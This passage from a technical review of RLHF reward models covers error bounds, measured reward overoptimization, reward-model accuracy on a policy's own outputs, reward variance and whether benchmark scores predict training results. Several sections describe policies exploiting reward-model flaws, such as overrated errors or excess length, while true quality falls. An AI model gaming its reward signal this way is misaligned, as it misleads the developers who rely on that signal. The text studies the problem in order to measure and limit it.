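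$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta] \le \sqrt{C\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\Delta^2]}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

In the flaw example, suppose the reward model overrates flawed outputs by 1 point and scores the rest correctly. Its mean squared error on the starting policy's outputs is 0.01. With β = 0.2, $C$ is about 36, so the average error after training is at most about $\sqrt{36 \times 0.01}$, or 0.6 points. The actual average error is also 0.6 points, since 60% of the outputs now have the flaw.

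Huang and colleagues prove that no method of choosing responses avoids this problem in every case. Any method can fall short of a better policy by at least a quarter of $\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's outputs and $C$ now compares the better policy with the starting one. For best-of-n, the worst-case shortfall also grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, even when the reward model's error stays the same. A low average error doesn't rule out these worst cases, but the results don't show how large the shortfall usually is.

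Fluri and colleagues also studied this gap in a 2024 paper that Wen and colleagues cite. They concluded, according to its subtitle, that low training error does not guarantee low regret. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best available one.

A more recent analysis follows the error from the learning of the reward through to the trained policy. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, replace each prompt and response with a list of normally distributed numbers. The true reward depends on only one weighted sum of those numbers, which is why this is called a single-index model. A small neural network first learns the weights and then the shape of the reward, and exponential tilting turns its scores into a policy. The part of the policy's shortfall that comes from errors in the learned reward is at most

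$$\frac{2\,M\,D}{\beta}\times(\text{error of the learned reward}).$$

$M$ is the largest absolute value of the true reward. The error is a root mean square that gives extra weight to high-reward responses, and adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change it. $D$ measures how well those weighted responses cover the policies between the ideal one and the learned one.

A smaller penalty coefficient lets training push the policy harder toward high reward, but it also increases $1/\beta$ and can make $D$ larger. Higuchi and colleagues conclude that the coefficient should be only as small as the accuracy of the learned reward allows. The bound gets worse when the fitting uses an imperfect reward model, instead of the observed rewards, to choose which responses get extra weight. The setting is much simpler than a language model, and an upper bound does not show how much a real policy would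 lose. But the bound does show that the relevant error is the one on the responses that training will favor.

### Measurements of overoptimization

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this decline carefully, in 2022, using models from the GPT-3 family. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to provide the reference, or "gold", reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against each smaller model with best-of-n or PPO.

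The smaller reward models' scores kept rising, while the reference reward rose at first and later fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The reference reward, measured from its starting level, closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n, the reference reward peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at $d = a/b$. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the reference reward declined later. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its reference reward peaked at about the same KL divergence. In their PPO runs, a KL penalty worked no better than stopping early, although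 they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Gao and colleagues took their labelled pairs from the starting policy, not from a pool of other models, and held back 10% of them to test the reward models. Overoptimization happened anyway, so testing on the starting policy's outputs does not remove the problem. The held-back pairs were still informative, since the team found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on these pairs held up equally well under optimization.

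Regressional Goodhart with normal noise can't make the reference reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes outputs beyond the range where the score correlates with quality. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to favor length. Optimization can then produce answers so long that extra length no longer helps.

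*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the RL formula also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. GPT-4's judgments served as the reference in that study.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyzes how much a policy can safely be optimized with a given amount of preference data. In the paper's theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of labelled comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence from the starting policy. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, moving further from the starting policy brings no more real improvement and risks overoptimization.

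They tested how the peak reference reward depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the reference and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 95% to 99% of its variation. More data helps slowly under this law, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. Their experiments selected or reweighted stored responses, up to 8,192 per prompt, so the law still needs to be tested in actual policy training.

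### When accuracy does carry over

The first requirement is good coverage, which means that the tested responses include the kinds of output the policy will write, in roughly similar proportions. Huang and colleagues give a guarantee of this sort for best-of-n. They show that best-of-n comes close to a better comparison policy if the reward model has a low average error on the starting policy's outputs, the comparison policy makes no response more than a modest factor more likely than the starting policy does, and n is about that factor times a logarithmic term. The guarantee weakens if n is much larger than this.

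More optimization also requires a larger test. Suppose a developer wants best-of-64 to return a flawed response less than 5% of the time. The flaw must then affect fewer than about 1 in 1,250 of the policy's outputs. To confirm this with 95% confidence, the developer would need to check about 3,700 outputs and find none with a flaw that the reward model overrates. For best-of-4, about 230 outputs would be enough.

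In RLHF, the benchmark has to keep covering the policy's outputs as the policy changes. A small update leaves most outputs about as likely as before, so a recent test remains informative for a while, but it may not after a long run with a weak penalty. Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new labels and retraining the reward model during a run. With $k$ equally spaced rounds of this, the final reference reward would rise by $b\,d\log k$. The estimate assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

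A benchmark can identify the best of several reward models even if it overstates how accurate each one is on the policy's outputs. If every candidate loses about 20 points of accuracy on those outputs, as in the first example with normal noise, the best one still ranks first on the benchmark. The choice goes wrong when some candidates lose much more than others, either because they rely on a cue that the policy's outputs lack or because they overrate a flaw that only the policy produces.

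## How accurate are reward models on a policy's own outputs, and is that accuracy enough?

Few studies test a reward model on a policy's own outputs, because doing so requires fresh responses and a trusted way to label them. Razin and colleagues provide the most direct measurement of how accuracy differs between a policy's own outputs and stored responses. They tested the same set of reward models on both, using the same prompts.

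### The same reward models on two sets of responses

Razin and colleagues used Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, as the policy and first fine-tuned it on 10,000 example answers. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with responses from other language models. They relabeled the collection with ArmoRM, a strong public reward model that served as the reference reward.

They then trained five reward models on 33,135 prompts, each starting from the fine-tuned Pythia. The models differed only in the source of their training pairs. The policy generated the pairs for 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the prompts, and the rest came from UltraFeedback. They tested the models on 500 other prompts, using both UltraFeedback's responses and ten new outputs per prompt from the starting policy.

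| Training pairs written by the policy | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Accuracy on the policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% |
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% |

The reward model trained without the policy's outputs ranked first on UltraFeedback but last on the policy's outputs, where it did only 9 points better than guessing. The ranking was reversed for the model trained only on the policy's outputs. With 500 prompts, each UltraFeedback figure has a standard error of about two points, so the order of the top three there could easily be due to chance, but a 13-point gap is far too large for that.

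In the table, training only on the policy's outputs raised accuracy on them from 58.7% to 66.0%, so roughly 7 of the 17.5 points that the 0% model lost came from unfamiliarity with this policy's writing. The other 10 or so remained even with that training, which fits the earlier argument that one policy's outputs are close in quality and therefore hard to rank.

This kind of reasoning isn't possible for most comparisons between datasets. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Reward models were trained on one preference dataset and tested on others meant to capture the same quality, such as helpfulness. With the simplest version of the method, they fell an average of 6.4 points short of the strong-supervision ceiling on unfamiliar datasets, compared with 1.0 point on the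 dataset they had trained on. The weak labels explain little of the 6.4-point gap, since about 5.2 points remained when the strong model learned from the original labels.

The cause is unclear because the datasets differ in their prompts, in who wrote the responses, in how annotators worked and in what the annotators preferred, and Le and colleagues say that their experiments can't separate these factors. Razin and colleagues kept the prompts and the labeler fixed and changed only the responses. To do this, they used a reward model, ArmoRM, as the reference reward, so their figures measure agreement with ArmoRM and not with people.

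### Reward variance

Razin and colleagues also argue that high accuracy would not be enough for RLHF, even if a developer measured it on the policy's own outputs. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the speed of training depends on how far apart they are. They measure the spread with the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two outputs to the same prompt:

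$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

In the triangle example, the starting policy's three answers score 2.0, 1.4 and 0.5, and the reward variance is 0.33. A second reward model that scored them 2.00, 1.94 and 1.85 would rank every pair the same way, but the variance would be 0.0033.

Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by a large number inflates their variance, so Razin and colleagues first put the scores on a common scale by dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 outputs to 500 prompts. The average reward variance is then roughly the share of all variation in score that lies between responses to the same prompt rather than between prompts. It was 0.63 for the reward model trained only on the policy's outputs, 0.31 for the one trained only on UltraFeedback, and 0.26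 for ArmoRM. About three quarters of the variation in ArmoRM's scores therefore came from differences between prompts, which don't help the policy choose between responses to the same prompt.

The link to training speed is easiest to see in a simplified policy with one adjustable number, or logit, for each possible response. Let $V$ be the policy's average score on a prompt. Increasing the logit of response $y$ changes $V$ at the rate $\pi(y)\,(r(y)-V)$. The squared length of the gradient, which sets how fast training can improve the score, is then

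$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\big(r(y)-V\big)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\big(r(y)-V\big)^2 = \mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)].$$

At the start of training, the policy still equals its frozen copy, so the KL penalty adds nothing. The gradient is therefore at most the square root of the reward variance, which is 0.57 for the first set of triangle scores and 0.057 for the second.

A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that training will be slow, because the gradient might grow after a few updates. The harder part of the proof rules this out by showing that the higher derivatives are small too. For language models in general, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

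$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim S}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3}.$$

The bound applies to the reference reward as well as to the reward model's own score. Reducing the variance a hundredfold, as in the triangle example, makes the minimum time 4.6 times as long. For the simplified policy, where the power is −1/2, it becomes ten times as long. Because the bound only sets a minimum time, high variance doesn't guarantee fast progress, or progress toward better responses.

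A second theorem compares a perfectly accurate reward model with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. Training with the accurate model can take arbitrarily long to improve the policy if the model's scores are close together, while training with the inaccurate one can be fast if it scores a single excellent response much higher than everything else. The speed in the second case depends on how likely the starting policy is to write that response, and a language model gives any particular long response a tiny probability. The theorem is therefore more useful as proof that accuracy alone doesn't determine how quickly a policy improves than as a description of likely reward models.

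The third theorem bears most directly on benchmarks. Suppose one reward model gives a high score only to a step-by-step version of the acute answer, and another only to a one-sentence version. A policy that often writes out its steps but almost never answers in one sentence will get varied scores from the first reward model and nearly identical scores from the second, so it will learn quickly from the first and hardly at all from the second. The result is reversed for a policy with the opposite habits, even if both policies are equally good at the start, so no single ranking of the two reward models is right for both. Razin and colleagues prove this theorem and the previous one for the simplified policy, with exact gradients and very small updates.

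None of this applies to best-of-n. Because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

### What tracked the policy's improvement

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained the Pythia-2.8B policy with each of the five reward models, using RLOO. They added a sixth, artificial reward model by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This model ranks every pair correctly, but its reward variance is only 0.11. They then compared each reward model's properties with the gain in the reference reward after one epoch, which in their software is half a pass through the training prompts.

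| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the gain in reference reward |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's outputs | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

They also trained a policy on ArmoRM's own scores. For the first couple of epochs, training on some of the imperfect reward models raised the reference reward faster than training on the reference reward itself. But with longer training, the gains from the imperfect models leveled off sooner and could turn into losses.

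With only six reward models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be distinguishable from zero at the 5% level, and the two negative correlations in the table are well short of that. In three repeats with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B, the correlation for reward variance was only 0.41, 0.26 and 0.39.

The artificial reward model also has a large influence on the result. It is designed to combine perfect accuracy with slow training, which lowers the correlation for accuracy. Multiplying the scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts means those prompts contribute almost nothing to training, and no one would build a reward model like that. The slowdown also depends on the algorithm. The experiments with the artificial model used RLOO, but GRPO rescales scores within each group, which should largely undo the compression.

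The published figures make it possible to see what happens without it. Razin and colleagues report several rank correlations for each experiment, and only one finishing order of the six reward models is consistent with all of them. Dropping the artificial model from that order and recalculating for the other five gives these rank correlations with the gain in reference reward:

| Experiment | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Reward variance |
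|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.9 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Pythia-1B, with a different reference reward | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.9 |

Among the trained reward models, higher accuracy on the policy's outputs was associated with larger gains in all four experiments, and higher accuracy on UltraFeedback with smaller gains. Reward variance was less consistently associated with gains. In every experiment, the reward model that had never been trained on the policy's outputs produced the smallest gains, even smaller than those from the artificial reward model.

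Each correlation is calculated from five reward models from a single recipe, so the exact values mean little. In the first and last experiments, variance and accuracy on the policy's outputs rank the five models in the same order, so we can't tell which of the two mattered. Still, the headline figure of −0.28 is not good evidence against measuring accuracy on the policy's outputs.

### Public reward models with several policies

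In a further experiment, Razin and colleagues trained each of several starting policies with each of four public reward models for one full pass through the prompts. The table shows the reward model's accuracy on the policy's outputs, followed by the gain in reference reward.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
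| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 83.8% | 70.0%, 0.148 | 73.7%, 0.278 | 75.8%, 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 80.2% | 70.0%, 0.176 | 71.6%, 0.280 | 73.1%, 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 86.0% | 70.5%, 0.173 | 73.7%, 0.320 | 75.1%, 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 80.0% | 63.9%, 0.108 | 67.6%, 0.274 | 64.7%, 0.101 |

Every reward model was 7 to 16 points less accurate on the policies' outputs than on UltraFeedback. RM-Tulu-V2-8B's lead on UltraFeedback may be partly due to its training data, since the released model's file name includes "uf", presumably for UltraFeedback.

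The best reward model also changed with the policy, as the third theorem predicts. RM-Tulu-V2-8B produced the largest gain for Llama-3.2-1B and the smallest for its Instruct version. Some of the other differences are too small to trust. When the team repeated the Llama-3.2-1B runs with GRPO, all four gains were between 0.274 and 0.290, and RM-Tulu-V2-8B no longer had a clear advantage.

RM-Gemma-2B shows why reward variance can't replace accuracy. It had the highest reward variance with every policy, and its own score rose the most in these runs, but the reference reward rose little. Its accuracy on UltraFeedback did not reveal the problem. It matched GRM-Gemma-2-2B there but was 4 to 8 points less accurate on the policies' outputs. Among the other three reward models, this accuracy differed by less than 3 points and did not predict which would do best. In this experiment, accuracy on the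 policy's outputs was therefore useful for rejecting a poor reward model but of little use for choosing among decent ones. RM-Gemma-2B also ranked last on RewardBench, so a developer could have rejected it without sampling from the policy.

### A judge that stayed reliable during training

A reward model's accuracy doesn't always drop on the policy's outputs. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) tracked a reward model throughout a training run on mathematics problems and found that it remained accurate.

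Agnihotri and Kapoor's reward model is a judge with about 27 billion parameters, which their company adapted from a Qwen language model to answer multiple-choice questions with probabilities. The reward is the probability the judge assigns to a response's final answer being correct, without access to the answer key. The researchers adjusted the judge's probabilities using 1,024 labeled responses from four other models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and made no further changes during training. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, then generated 25,600 responses over 100 steps of GRPO training. The researchers labeled each response using the answer key, for measurement only.

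The judge stayed fairly well calibrated. Across score levels, its probabilities differed from the actual share of correct responses by an average of 7.4 percentage points. Its average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout the run, so the policy did not find a way to inflate its scores. The policy's accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of math problems, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% after training on the answer key and 72.8% after training on random rewards.

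The judge also separated the policy's right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.956. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The same judge had a lower AUROC, 0.877, on the MATH responses in LMArena's benchmark. The two sets also contain different problems, which may account for much of the gap.

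An AUROC of 0.956 is less impressive than 95.6% accuracy on pairs of responses to the same problem, because AUROC also compares responses to different problems. Suppose the policy gets 95% of its answers right on easy problems and 5% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A judge that gave every response to an easy problem the same high score, and every response to a hard problem the same low score, would have an AUROC of 0.95. It would be useless for training, since it couldn't tell apart two responses to the same problem. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's run, 57% of the groups of eight responses were all right or all wrong, so differences between problems probably contributed a good deal to the AUROC.

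Their results within groups are more relevant to training. When exactly one of the eight responses was correct, the judge scored it highest 59.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, this corresponds to about 87% accuracy on pairs. That is still far above the 59% to 66% that Razin and colleagues measured for their five reward models.

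Problems with an answer key are probably an easier case, because choosing between a right answer and a wrong one is never a close call in the way that choosing between two similar chat responses is. The judge was also about 15 times the size of the policy and could presumably solve many of the problems itself. It did worse where it couldn't check the answer by reading. Among the benchmark responses that it scored above 0.9, only 74% of the Python programs and 76% of the answers to graduate-level science questions were correct.

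The judge was less accurate on harder problems, even within mathematics. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another policy only on the 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed. The judge's AUROC fell to 0.89, and it became overconfident, giving answers an average 28% probability of being correct when only 17% were. It recognized just 65% of the correct answers. The policy improved by 1.9 points on MATH500, compared with 3.1 for a policy trained on the answer key, but each was trained only once, so the difference could be noise.

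The study also shows that a better reward model may change the policy very little. As a control, Agnihotri and Kapoor used the same underlying Qwen model as a judge, but read its probabilities directly from its next-word predictions. This judge had an AUROC of 0.943 and almost twice the reward model's calibration error. The policy trained with it reached 75.5%, 1.3 points below the policy trained with the reward model, which is within the noise. One possible explanation is that some groups contain only right or only wrong answers, which leaves a reward model nothing useful to rank.

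### Accuracy later in training

The accuracy figures from Razin and colleagues describe the starting policy, and few studies report accuracy at successive stages of training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) does so for a toy problem. The policy outputs a point on a square instead of text, and the true reward is a bumpy surface over that square. The reward model is a neural network with four hidden units, too small to fit the whole surface.

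At first the reward model ranked the policy's points accurately. As the policy moved, accuracy fell quickly, and the true reward rose and then declined. Ackermann and colleagues then refitted the reward model to the same labels, giving more weight to points the current policy was likely to produce. This restored accuracy near the policy, and three rounds of training brought the policy close to the best possible result. More labels from the starting policy would not have had the same effect. When a reward model can't represent the true reward exactly, even unlimited data from that policy generally gives a different fit from the one that suits a later policy.

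For language models, Ackermann and colleagues report how often the policy's responses beat reference responses, but not the reward model's accuracy. On a summarization task, their method raised this win rate from 62.9% to 73.6%. It is doubtful how much of the gain came from the reward model being more accurate on the new outputs. To keep the weights stable, the method raises each one to the power 0.001, so a response that has become a million times as likely gets only about 1.4% more weight. In a separate comparison, ordinary PPO had a win rate of 59.6%. Measuring the KL penalty from a more recent policy, without changing the reward model, raised it to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

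*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained a policy with a judge, each with 4 billion parameters, and measured the policy's Elo rating, a single number calculated from pairwise comparisons, as in chess. Between steps 320 and 460, late in the run, the policy's rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 according to the judge that trained it but fell from 803 to 502 according to the reference judge.

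On the usual Elo scale, this means the training judge would prefer the later policy's response about 72% of the time, and the reference judge about 15%. The two judges can therefore agree on at most 43% of the comparisons. By the reference judge's standard, the training judge was less accurate than chance at identifying which of the two policies had written the better response. It may still have ranked responses from a single training step correctly, which is the comparison that matters for each update.

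Other evidence is indirect. In *It Takes Two* (2024), a reward model passed its checks on held-out data but performed poorly on many of the policy's responses during training, and removing the affected data improved the result. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that keeps adapting the reward model to the policy's latest responses. The true reward rose faster with this method than with ordinary PPO.

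In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026), judges trained on the policy's own responses produced better policies than judges trained on other models' responses. They also did better than GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model without such training. But the method needed a judge stronger than the policy. Such a judge is easy to find for a small model but doesn't exist for the most capable model available.

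## Do the reward models with the best benchmark scores train the best policies?

Often they don't. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models to validate RewardBench 2. Some reward models with middling scores produced policies as good as those from much higher scorers, and the three with the highest scores produced some of the weakest policies. Yet the same three did best when the team used them for best-of-n sampling.

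### Best-of-16 follows the benchmark

For the best-of-n test, the team collected 16 responses to each prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a model fine-tuned on example answers but not yet on preferences. The prompts came from seven standard evaluations of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and chat. For each of 113 reward models, the team took the response it scored highest on each prompt and graded these as if they were Tulu's only answers. Across the reward models, the average grade had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. Most of the benchmark's responses came from other models, so this is good evidence that accuracy can carry over to a new policy's outputs.

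A developer choosing among good reward models should expect a weaker relationship. Malik and colleagues deliberately trained some reward models on reversed preference labels, and including very bad reward models makes any correlation look stronger. They published individual results for the 17 reward models that they also used to train policies. The correlation across these 17 is 0.92, but it falls to 0.66 without the three trained on reversed labels.

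The choice of generator also contributed to the figure of 0.87. The team used a weak model because stronger ones answered too many questions correctly. With the stronger models, a reward model's results on one evaluation no longer predicted its results on another, so there was no consistent best-of-n performance for a benchmark to predict. The figure is therefore weak evidence about policies that are already good at the task.

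### PPO does not

In the training experiment, all 17 reward models were used to train the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on prompts from the Tulu 3 preference data with a penalty coefficient β of 0.05. The team averaged each policy's scores on nine evaluations and reported the best checkpoint from several training settings. The starting policy averaged 54.1.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
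|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, with Tulu preference data | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three built on Tulu, with reversed labels | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, with other preference data only | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The last two columns average different sets of evaluations, so a best-of-16 figure can't be compared directly with a PPO figure.

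The nine reward models in the first row differ by 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them differ by only 1.2 points. The correlation between benchmark score and training result in this group is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with only nine models. The benchmark did identify the reward models with reversed labels, so it was useful for rejecting bad ones.

The reward models in the last row had the highest benchmark scores and the highest best-of-16 results of all 17. Their policies improved by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 for the first group. Comparing two of the reward models isolates the cause well, because they had the same training data, learning rate and number of passes through the data but started from different models. The one that started from Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 67.9 on the benchmark, and its policy reached 60.4. The one that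 started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.9, and its policy reached 54.5. A second Llama-based reward model trained the same way scored 71.9, and its policy reached 55.8.

The Llama-based reward models also took the top three places on RewardBench, RM-Bench and the correctness half of LMArena's benchmark. Across the 17 reward models, these benchmarks and RewardBench 2 correlate with one another at 0.95 or more, so checking more than one would have added little information.

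### Similar policies from unequal reward models

An earlier experiment found the same flat relationship with a larger policy. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) built four reward models from Tulu 2, two with 13 billion parameters and two with 70 billion. At each size, they trained one on UltraFeedback and the other on a mixture that added several other preference datasets. The policy, Tulu 2 13B, scored 56.8 on their evaluations before training with these reward models.

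| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 |

The policy trained with the highest-scoring reward model on RewardBench had the lowest average score, although the policies' averages differ by only 1.2 points. Ranking the reward models by their best-of-16 results put the best one for training first, but put the second best last.

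The policies' average scores are similar partly because the evaluations include skills that preference training hardly changes, such as factual knowledge. Averaging over these can hide a real difference in one skill. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the policies ranged from 51.0% to 58.0%, and the one trained with the 70B UltraFeedback reward model was clearly ahead. Malik and colleagues also averaged over varied skills, so their nine similar policies may differ more than the averages suggest.

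### Where the Llama-based reward models failed

Poor judgment of the starting policy's outputs probably does not explain why the three Llama-based reward models failed. They picked better responses from the starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, than any of the other 14 reward models did. A developer who tested all 17 on fresh samples from that policy would still have chosen one of the three that trained poor policies.

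If these reward models failed because training changed the policy's outputs, they must have failed early enough to prevent most of the usual gain. The published figures are for the best checkpoint of each run, so a policy that improved and then declined would be reported at its peak. The policies trained with these reward models never scored more than 2.3 points above the start at any checkpoint the team evaluated.

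Low reward variance is another possible explanation, since it slows PPO but doesn't affect best-of-16. Malik and colleagues cite Razin and colleagues' work on this but don't report the reward variance of their models, so the explanation remains untested.

The scale of the scores may matter too. Multiplying every score by a constant $c$ changes the training objective to

$$c\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = c\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\beta}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}\right),$$

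which has the same solution as keeping the scores and dividing the penalty coefficient by $c$. A single value of β can thus be a strong penalty for one reward model and a weak one for another. The team repeated the Llama-based runs with β = 0.0325 and found the same gap. That is equivalent to multiplying the scores by about 1.5, and the natural scales of two reward models can differ by more. A wider search over β would show whether some of the gap comes from a poorly matched penalty.

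Unfamiliar prompts are a less likely cause, because all three Llama-based reward models had been trained on the Tulu preference data, which supplied the prompts for PPO.

### Does the reward model need to share the policy's lineage?

Malik and colleagues conclude that, for RLHF, the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. They call this kind of reward model "on-policy", although the term normally describes responses that the policy writes. They advise taking the data and training method of a high-scoring reward model and using them to train a model from the policy's lineage.

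"Lineage" here includes fine-tuning, so Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct count as different lineages even though both come from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the nine successful reward models started from a later version of Tulu that had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the reward model doesn't need to start from exactly the same checkpoint as the policy.

The experiment doesn't show whether the Llama-based reward models did worse because their lineage didn't match the policy's or because they are generally weaker in PPO. Finding out would require using both kinds of reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. If matching lineage matters, the Llama-based ones should produce the better policies. The team could test only one outside lineage because the reward models had to split text into the same tokens as the policy.

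A reward model doesn't have to share the policy's lineage to work. Razin and colleagues improved policies built on Pythia with reward models built on Llama and Gemma. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) describes training a Qwen policy with a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Neither study shows whether a reward model from the policy's own lineage would have worked better.

One possible mechanism is self-preference. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favor text from their own model family, even when comparing only reward models with the same training data. But a fixed bonus for Tulu's text would raise all the scores in PPO equally, so it would not affect what the policy learns.

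Self-preference matters in training only if the bonus varies among the policy's own outputs. Suppose that a reward model adds $\lambda \log q(y \mid x)$ to an otherwise sound score $r_0$, where $q$ is the language model it started from. The ideal policy is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; q(y \mid x)^{\lambda/\beta}\; e^{\,r_0(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If $q$ is the starting policy, the bonus mostly makes that policy's typical responses more likely. If $q$ is another model, the bonus pulls the policy toward that model's typical responses. Even a small bonus can matter. With λ = 0.01 and β = 0.05, if one response is $e^{10}$ times as likely as another under $q$, the bonus multiplies the ratio of their probabilities after training by about 7. The probabilities of long responses often differ by a factor far larger than $e^{10}$.

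This is a hypothesis about reward models, but research on language models acting as judges gives it some support. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a finding by Wataoka and colleagues that judges give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. But the hypothesis doesn't explain why the policies ended up weak. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is a capable model, so it isn't obvious why becoming more like it would lower a policy's scores on standard evaluations by several points.

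Reward models keep some preferences of the pretrained models they are built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom". The difference appeared even between two reward models trained by the same developer on the same preference data. Christian and colleagues traced it to the probabilities the pretrained models give these words.

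Their finding makes lineage effects plausible in general but does not explain this one well. Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a pretrained model, so any preferences from pretraining should be much the same in both. Any difference between them must come from fine-tuning.

Self-preference is also not universal among judges. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) measured it in 20 models. Eight favored their own text, nine favored other models' text, and three showed almost no bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own responses after controlling for quality, but Llama 3 8B disfavored its own, and neither Llama nor Mistral models favored their own families. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* found no detectable preference for a model's own text, but it cites another study in which judges from four families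 gave related models an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points. A developer who knows only that a reward model and a policy are related therefore can't tell whether the reward model will favor the policy's outputs, disfavor them, or do neither.

### When the reward model learned from other data

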